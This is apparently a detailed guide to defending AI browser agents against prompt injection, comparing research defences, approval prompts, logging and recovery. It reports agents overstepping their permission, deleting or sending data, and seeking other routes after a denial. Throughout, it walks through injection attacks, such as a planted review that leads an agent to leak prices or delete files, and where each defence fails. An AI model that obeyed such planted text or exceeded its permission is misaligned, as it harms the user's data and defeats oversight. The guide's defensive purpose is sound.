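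When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the smallest set of policies that allows the task. The model receives the user's request and the policies but no web pages, so text planted in a page can't influence the selection. The user confirms the selection, and ceLLMate then enforces it until the user changes it. By default, ceLLMate blocks actions on sites unrelated to the task.

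Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Each model chose exactly the right policies for more than 94 percent of the tasks in every category. Some mistakes were harmless refusals, but others granted more than the task needed, and a user who confirmed the policies without reading them would not have caught those mistakes.

To test ceLLMate's enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had complete control of the agent. They wrote twelve scripts that attempted attacks on GitLab, including deleting a project and adding an attacker's login key. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on an issue, and ceLLMate blocked all twelve attacks. Pages took 7 to 15 percent longer to load with ceLLMate running.

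This is good evidence that the blocking works for actions outside the policy. The scripts didn't test attacks that use permitted actions. An agent allowed to comment on issues could post a secret in a comment, because ceLLMate doesn't check what the agent writes. ceLLMate also doesn't track whether a stranger's text led the agent to make a request.

For the supplier task, ceLLMate would let the agent view the supplier's site but deny it access to mail and storage, which stops both branches. The user has to name the site, because ceLLMate rejects requests that don't make clear which sites they concern. A request to "buy a coffee maker" that names no shop would get no permissions. The detailed limits also depend on operators. Meng and colleagues wrote the list for GitLab by hand, covering 51 kinds of request, and any action missing from such a list stays as exposed as it is now.

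### Hiding what strangers wrote

The model can't follow an instruction in the planted review if it never receives the review. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, UCM, that replaces text the site's owner can't vouch for with a placeholder, such as "review 3". The agent still sees the menus, buttons and official product descriptions.

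When the agent needs information from a hidden text, it sends a question to a second, quarantined model, which can read the text but can't act. The agent has to specify the kind of answer it expects: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one choice from a list of at most ten. An instruction to open a web address doesn't fit any of these, so it can't reach the agent. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two such models.

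Nikolić and colleagues tested agents on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, and the agents completed about as many with UCM as without it. UCM raised the median cost per task by 5 to 84 percent, depending on the model and the type of task. About 15 percent of the tasks cost less with UCM, probably because the agent had less clutter to look through.

On a working copy of GitLab, the agent could no longer complete four of 41 types of task because they required free text, such as a contributor's name. It could complete them once the user could approve the text before the agent saw it.

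In the supplier example, both branches end at step 2, even if the user is logged in to everything. The agent can count the reviews that mention late delivery, but it can't quote one without the user's approval. Email is harder, because strangers write most of the messages and a useful summary needs more than numbers and dates.

#### Wrong answers and wrong labels

UCM blocks instructions from the hidden text, but it can't guarantee that the answers are true. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it queries the quarantined model about each one in turn. If an attacker's project name causes that model to answer yes incorrectly, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project, even though every answer had the permitted form.

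The protection also depends on correct labels. On three large websites, Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark everything written by outsiders. They then tested the effect of one wrong label by running strengthened attacks on a GitLab agent that used Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time without a defence, never with correct labels, and 6 percent of the time when one label wrongly marked the text containing the attack as trusted.

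A model can write the rules if the site's owner doesn't. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the structure of each page with the text removed, so that planted text couldn't affect the labelling. The model missed none of the kinds of outside content on Reddit, but it missed 5.8 percent on Booking.com and 8.5 percent on GitLab. Even these low rates matter, because an attacker needs only one unmarked place to write.

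### SPIDES: tracking trust and readers together

UCM tracks whether text is trustworthy but not whether it is private. SOPGuard tracks where text came from, but a single site can hold both public and private text. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses information-flow control to address both trust and privacy. It labels data by who may read it and whether it is trusted, and restricts actions that would violate those labels.

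#### Labels and hidden values

The user keeps a list of trusted origins, which has to include every site where the user has an account. The operators of those sites add two labels to the parts of their pages:

- An integrity label marks the text as trusted if the operator vouches for it and as untrusted otherwise.
- A reader label lists who may see the text, which can be the user, particular origins or everyone.

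On a shopping site, a product's name would be trusted and public, a customer's review untrusted and public, and a saved card number trusted but readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything on unlisted sites as untrusted and public.

The agent's context has the same two labels and starts as trusted and public. If showing the agent some text would make either label stricter, SPIDES replaces the text with a variable, a numbered stand-in. The agent can pass the variable to a quarantined model, to summarise a review for example, and SPIDES stores the result as another variable. The agent can report that result to the user without reading it.

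Sometimes the agent has to know a variable's value before it can choose its next action. It can reveal the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's restrictions, and the context's labels can only become stricter. After the agent reads an untrusted review, its context is untrusted for the rest of the task. After it reads the card number, only the user and the shop remain permitted readers of the context.

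#### The two policies

SPIDES checks the labels against two policies before each action:

- **Trusted action** holds if neither the context nor the input to the action contains untrusted information.
- **Permitted flow** holds if the origin that would receive the data may read everything in the context and every hidden value in the input.

Let *R*<sub>ctx</sub> be the permitted readers of the context and *R*<sub>arg</sub> the permitted readers of the hidden values in the input. The policy permits a flow to origin *o* only if *o* is in both sets, written *o* ∈ *R*<sub>ctx</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>arg</sub>. While the card number is in the context, the agent can type into the shop's form but not into a forum's.

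The policy that applies depends on the action and its target:

| Action | Target | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a page, switching tabs | Any site | Nothing |
| Clicking, opening an address, submitting a form | Trusted site | Trusted action |
| Clicking, opening an address, submitting a form | Untrusted site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Typing or choosing an option without submitting | Any site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
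| Running code | Any site | SPIDES always blocks it |

If an action fails its policy, SPIDES prompts the user to approve it. It applies the strictest test to clicks on trusted sites because the user may be logged in there, and SPIDES can't predict whether a click will open a menu or delete an account. It also blocks code, since a script could contact any site or press any button. Blocking code would have removed the ability that Zenity used to copy whole mailboxes through Claude in Chrome.

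Elsewhere, either policy is enough. If no untrusted text has influenced the agent, an attacker can't have chosen the recipient, so SPIDES allows the agent to send private data even to a site that isn't on the reader list. This lets users share their own data without constant interruptions. But the trusted-action policy could also allow leaks that involve no attacker, like those in the *AgentTell* study, where agents revealed private facts through ordinary choices.

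In the supplier example, the planted review stays hidden from the agent while a quarantined model summarises it. If the agent reads the review directly, the agent's context becomes untrusted. The agent then needs the user's approval to open the mail or storage site, click "Delete", or send the prices to the attacker. If the user refuses, neither the deletion nor the sending goes ahead.

#### The MicroNet test

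Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 linked websites, to compare SPIDES with other defences. It includes a shop, a social network and a search engine, with correct labels throughout. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks aim to trigger unauthorised actions and half aim to leak data, using text planted on hostile sites, in users' posts and in embedded frames.

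Each test was run five times with each of five models, and the table gives average percentages. Each model's overall rates are calculated from the published results for different kinds of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, SOPGuard | Attacks succeeded, UCM | Attacks succeeded, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
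| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1 | 86.1 | 95.7 | 57.9 | 6.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2 | 77.2 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 73.2 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 65.7 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 5.4 | 0 |

With SPIDES, agents completed between 67.1 and 86.1 percent of the tasks. Completion rates fell by at most 11 percentage points compared with no defence, and Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it. This was partly because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages from the main model, whereas without it the provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks involving that material. The estimated price per task was $0.37 to $1.42, about twice as high as without a defence.

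SOPGuard checks only transfers between sites, which left attack rates of 53.2 to 73.2 percent. In one attack, a message on the social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address but stopped it from clicking "Save changes", because the message had made the context untrusted.

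SOPGuard also required approval for harmless transfers. In one task, the agent had to take a product's name from a deals site to a shopping search engine to check the normal price. SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs, while SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of them.

UCM's overall attack success rates of 4.6 to 6.8 percent are nearly as low as those of SPIDES, but they depend on the mix of attacks. Fifty of the 56 attacks used planted instructions, and UCM stopped all of them. The other six supplied false data that the agent needed for a decision, and UCM let through between 43 and 63 percent of those. Its overall rate would have been much higher in a test with a larger share of false-data attacks.

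SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. To make the comparison fairer, Zverev and colleagues also required the other defences to ask for approval whenever they couldn't match SPIDES's protection. Under that rule, with at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model.

#### How far the zero goes

The test assumed an unusually powerful attacker. Whenever planted instructions reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's. This makes SPIDES's attack success rate of zero more impressive, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the instructions. The high rates for the other defences don't predict how often they would fail in practice. In Anthropic's own browser tests, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but in this test 71.8 percent succeeded against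 the same model without a defence.

The weakest assumption is that every label is correct. Zverev and colleagues made the websites themselves, so they knew which text was private and who had written it. Real operators would have to label their pages and keep the labels up to date. If the operator of a trusted site forgets to label something, SPIDES treats it as trusted and public, the most dangerous default for a customer's review or a private message. Defaulting to "untrusted" would be safer but would cause more interruptions until the operator finished labelling.

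The simulated user was also ideal, approving every request during ordinary tasks and refusing every request that an attacker had influenced. A real user who approves requests out of habit could let some of the attacks through, so the result of zero successful attacks depends on both SPIDES and a perfectly attentive user.

SPIDES also assumes that typing has no lasting effect until the agent submits the text, but some online documents save each change automatically. If the site hosting such a document is allowed to read the private data, an agent under an attacker's influence could type that data into a document the attacker also has open. The reader labels wouldn't prevent this because they name websites, not individual users.

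Zverev and colleagues left out file uploads and several other browser tools. None of the ordinary tasks needed them, but the results don't cover an agent that can attach a tax return to a form. Their version also reads pages only as text, so an AI browser that works from screenshots would need another way to hide untrusted and private content.

### When the task needs the mailbox

Suppose the user wants the supplier's prices compared with last year's quotes instead of a summary. The agent then needs the mailbox, so the limits differ more in what they allow:

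| Limit | The comparison | Leaking branch | Deleting branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out profile | Can't run | Stops at L3 | Stops at D3 |
| Lockdown Mode | Can't run, because agent mode is off | Can't start | Can't start |
| One-origin rule | Can't run after the agent reads the supplier's page | Stops at L3 | Stops at D3 |
| SOPGuard | Runs | Needs approval for a form, but a web address may get through | Continues |
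| Chrome's full design | Runs, with mail as read-only | Stops at L4 | Stops at D3 |
| ceLLMate | Runs, if the mail provider supports it | Stops at L4 | Stops at D3 |
| UCM | Runs, with prices passed on as numbers | Stops at step 2 | Stops at step 2 |
| SPIDES | Runs | Stops at step 2, or needs approval if the agent reveals the review | Stops at step 2, or needs approval if the agent reveals the review |

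The entries for UCM and SPIDES assume correct labels on both sites. The entry for Chrome assumes that Google has added the read-only set. Without that set, the agent could use the mailbox to email the prices to the attacker or delete the quotes, and only the Critic or a confirmation request could stop it.

SOPGuard, ceLLMate, UCM and SPIDES exist as research code, so most buyers in December 2026 have to work with the cruder limits, which they can still combine. A company could run the comparison in a separate profile that is signed in to the mailbox but not to cloud storage. This protects the purchasing folder without using labels or relying on the model. The mailbox remains exposed, so the company has to decide which actions there need a person's approval.

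## Choosing approvals, keeping records and recovering

An approval is a pause in which the browser shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for a yes or no. Each pause takes some of the user's attention, so it matters where in a chain the pauses come.

### Where to ask

In the supplier example, the first useful points to ask for approval are L3 and D3, where the agent is about to add private data to the context that holds the planted review. The user can easily judge the request, because the summary needs neither mail nor storage. But if the user has asked for a comparison with last year's quotes, approving L3 is correct, and the planted review stays in the context.

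For that task, the main chance to stop a leak comes just before data leaves. An approval request at that point is harder to judge because the user may see only a long web address, and the data in it may be encoded, as in the CometJacking attack. The browser also has to pause before it loads the address, unlike in the calendar attack, where Comet's warning came late. It needs the same pause before it sends emails, publishes posts or changes sharing.

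An approval also helps before a change the user can't undo, so a prompt matters more at D5, where the agent empties the bin, than at D4. A prompt at D4 is still worthwhile if the agent would move thousands of files at once.

An agent that asked before every click would cover all of these points, but users would find it hard to spot the important requests among the routine ones. SPIDES averaged fewer than two approvals per completed task, so an agent can protect users without constantly interrupting them, at least on sites that label their content.

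### Why approving a plan may not be enough

Some products ask the user to approve a plan at the start. In the classic version of Claude's side panel, the plan lists the websites Claude will use and the approach it will take. Anthropic says Claude then works independently within the plan but asks again before it uses another site or takes certain sensitive actions. Gemini in Chrome also shows a plan before it begins.

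A plan works well for the summary task because it would list only the supplier's site, so opening the mail would need a new approval. It works less well when the attacker's step fits inside the plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

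The user wanted a file to go to the auditor, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Approving the plan doesn't help either, because the user did that before the agent had read the note. The same could happen in the price comparison. That plan has to include access to the mailbox, which is all an attacker needs to email the prices out or delete the quotes.

People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of that gap probably comes from users who reject a plan to improve it. Still, a plan is a good place to set which sites the agent may use, as long as sending and irreversible changes need their own approvals later.

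### The current settings

The table shows the choices each product offers and the actions that always prompt the user, whichever choice they make. The entries for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini come mostly from the vendors' pages. Those for Comet come from ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* and The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*, which describe the browser as it was in late 2025.

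| Product | Choices | Prompts whatever the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Manual, automatic or skip | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering sensitive information (doubtful in skip mode) |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | For new sites: always ask (default), automatic check or always allow | Payments, bookings and other commitments that are hard to reverse |
| ChatGPT built-in browser | Asks about each new site unless the user has allowed it or chosen a looser setting | None stated; it "may ask" before saving a file |
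| ChatGPT Chrome extension | Allow a site for one chat, always allow it, or decline | Browsing history, downloads and uploads |
| Gemini in Chrome | Auto browse on or off | Sites on a fixed list of sensitive ones; Gemini "aims to" ask before sending messages, changing data or submitting forms |
| Comet, late 2025 | Browse by hand, allow once or allow automatically | Logging in and buying |

In manual mode, Claude asks before each action, though the user can respond by allowing all actions on a website. In automatic mode, software checks each action, then lets it run, blocks it or asks the user. If the software keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking about each one. Automatic mode is the default in the newer Cowork side panel, which users on Max and Team plans already use. That panel doesn't show the user a plan of action to approve, even in manual mode.

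Anthropic's guide contradicts itself about skip mode, saying that Claude doesn't pause to ask but also listing three kinds of action that need explicit permission in every mode. A reviewer can check whether Claude asks first by telling it, in skip mode, to type an invented home address into a harmless form. Manual mode also has limits, since Zenity stole a whole mailbox with Claude set to ask before acting.

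ChatGPT treats access to a site and approval of an action as separate decisions. Even if the user lets the cloud browser open every website, which OpenAI doesn't recommend, ChatGPT should still ask before it pays for something. The extension has a stricter rule for downloads than the built-in browser. According to the extension's Chrome Web Store listing, *ChatGPT*, ChatGPT always asks before it downloads or uploads a file.

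Google makes weaker promises for most actions, and warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission. The check for sensitive sites seems more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. 9to5Google quotes Google as saying that Chrome compares each site with a fixed list, which covers sites for banking transactions and personal medical information. A reviewer should test whether the list includes their own company's webmail. Gemini may also hand some steps to the user, such as making a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account.

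Perplexity tightened Comet's confirmations in February 2026, so anyone choosing Comet should check the settings in the product itself.

### Whether people read the prompts

Security researchers doubted approval prompts long before AI browsers existed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from 2007 to 2010, including one on browser phishing warnings and one on Windows prompts for administrator rights. They conclude that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent prompts cause fatigue, which leads to less secure habits.

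The largest recent experiment produced similar results. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would.

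*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied tasks closer to those of an AI browser. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve or reject each action still approved 40 percent of the ones that went beyond the request.

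Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they set 114 of 140 to "ask". They then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight can be useful. But the result suggests that rules help most when they allow or block an action without asking. An employer can set a rule to "never" for staff who wouldn't do so themselves.

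People may miss dangerous requests partly because delegating changes what they look for. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that their main question shifts from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. The participants readily caught faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident. A leak through a web address also causes no visible failure.

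Tired users also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an earlier browser agent from OpenAI. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative page designs but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

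### Letting software review the actions

If people approve most of what they see, a program might be a better reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions.

Anthropic also commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review on. This is only weak evidence that the review helps, because attacks on recent Claude models without it succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, since 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer, compared with 5.83 percent with Codex's automatic review.

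The strongest evidence against automatic review comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They recorded actions by Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. The products' own automatic reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of these actions. Stronger models did not consistently do better.

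The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's commands were plainly dangerous, whereas most of the actions in the second study were wrong only because of a rule nobody had stated. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up old files but mean only their own. For 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, the reviewers approved only 8 to 26 percent of those 132 actions. When the agents repeated 384 tasks with the rules included, they proposed no excessive actions.

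A user can therefore help the reviewer by adding a sentence, such as "archive this month's newsletters, and don't delete or send anything". An ordinary user's rules will probably work less well than those of Yang and colleagues, who took theirs from the answer key.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar weakness. The reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

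All of these tests used coding agents or a purpose-built browser connection, and the browser products differ from those setups in at least one important way. The reviewer in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so text planted in a file can't influence it directly. The reviewer in Claude in Chrome can also receive the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, and a screenshot may contain an attacker's text.

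For routine clicks, automatic review is probably safer than review by a person who has already answered fifty prompts. But it is a poor substitute for a person at the few points where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic suggests manual mode for money, important files and messages sent in the user's name.

### What an approval should show

The content of an approval prompt greatly affects how often people approve unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge safe and unsafe requests, with each volunteer seeing one of four prompt designs. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details reduced this to 43 percent, and adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33 percent. The fourth design reduced it to 24 percent by joining the same facts as the third into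 a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

The last improvement was small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence for including the facts is stronger than the evidence for arranging them in any particular way. The fuller prompts also took about twice as long to answer (33 seconds for the fourth design, compared with 16 for the first), which is practical a few times a day but not at every click.

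At L4 in the supplier example, a useful prompt would show:

- the exact action, taken from the browser and not from the agent's description of it
- the destination, including the site where any redirect ends
- the data that would leave, in readable form, and where the agent found it
- the source of the request, which here is a customer's review, next to the user's own words
- whether the user could undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends

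The approval prompt would then show that the agent is trying to send four prices from private emails to an unfamiliar site because of an instruction in a review. Few people would approve that. The browser has to trace the instruction's source itself, since an agent under an attacker's influence may give a false reason. If it can't, the prompt should show the source as unknown.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a denial, so refusing a request may not end the attempt. If a request has nothing to do with the task, the user should stop the whole task.

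### Keeping a record

Someone who investigates an attack has to work backwards from the damage to the text that caused it. For that, the log needs to hold:

- the user's request in its original words, with the time
- every address the browser requested and the one where it arrived, including requests in the background
- the text the agent read, and the page or message it came from
- each action with its actual input, such as the words typed or the file chosen
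- each approval prompt as the user saw it, with the answer
- the result, such as a deleted file or a changed permission
- the sources of any text or file the agent created

The last item would reveal the problem with report.csv. Hossain and colleagues built a system that links each file the agent writes to the history of everything that went into it. The system records the agent's actions and ignores the agent's account of them. In a separate test without volunteers, it detected 89 percent of 120 forbidden steps. When it also blocked suspicious actions, the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43 to 5 percent for one agent.

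Commercial products record much less. OpenAI stores what its extension does in Chrome only if it becomes part of the conversation, and keeps no separate, complete record. OpenAI says ChatGPT lists activity involving website-provided tools in order and groups it by site. Google puts an icon beside the sites Gemini visited in Chrome's history and keeps the chats on an activity page. Claude saves its side-panel sessions and a history of permissions.

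In the supplier example, Chrome's history might well show the web address that included the prices, but it wouldn't show words typed into a form or data that a script sent in the background. A company can fill some of these gaps with its own network records and the activity logs of its mail and storage services. It should restrict access to the combined log, which will contain much of the private data that the attacker wanted.

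### Recovering from the supplier attack

Suppose the user finds the purchasing folder gone and a strange address in the browser's history. The order of repairs matters because an attacker who still has access can undo them.

1. **Stop the agent.** Closing the computer may not do this, because ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps working. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse, may also carry on in a remote browser after the user presses "Stop" in Chrome's side panel. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press "Stop" in Spark's own text box.
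2. **End the sessions.** First copy the chat and the browsing history, since a later clean-up could destroy the evidence. Then sign out of mail and storage on every device, using the services' own security pages. OpenAI lets users sign the cloud browser out of a site by clearing that site's data. The user should also disconnect linked services and withdraw any standing permissions. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains where to find the list of allowed sites.
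3. **Change exposed credentials.** These include any password, login code or access key in the emails and files the agent opened. Make the changes in a browser without an agent.
4. **Restore the deleted files.** Look in the trash first. If the agent emptied it, the user needs a backup or the provider's help. Time limits for recovery vary by service and plan, so a company should look up its own in advance and keep them with its emergency instructions.
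5. **Check forwarding rules and recovery addresses.** A forwarding rule can keep sending new mail to the attacker after the password has changed. Check sharing permissions too. If the agent opened the account settings, or the record doesn't show whether it did, do this before step 3.
6. **Remove the planted text.** It may survive in old chats, saved memories and false history entries. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the extension from using saved memories, but the user should still delete the bad ones. An unfamiliar instruction file in the Downloads folder should go too.

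None of this brings back the leaked prices. The company may have to tell the other suppliers that a stranger has seen their quotes.

### Settings for four common uses

The settings below assume a separate browser profile signed in only to the accounts listed. Anthropic advises against using Claude in Chrome with work accounts that hold sensitive company data, so a company that uses it for sensitive mail or shared files accepts a risk Anthropic warns about. For purchases, the agent should not be allowed to use the shop's chat assistant, because Atlas placed an order through one after OpenAI had blocked the purchase button.

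| Use | Accounts | Actions to allow | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | None | Searching, opening and reading pages | Automatic review for reading; a person approves any sign-in, download or upload |
| Reading mail | One mailbox, with no cloud storage or password manager | Searching and reading messages, drafting replies | A person approves sending, deleting, changing settings and opening any other site |
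| Editing shared files | An account that can open only the folder concerned, with a backup elsewhere | Reading and editing files in that folder | A person approves deletions, bulk moves or renames, and any change to sharing |
| Buying | The shop's account, without a saved card if possible | Comparing products and filling the cart | The user checks the item, price and delivery address, then pays in person |
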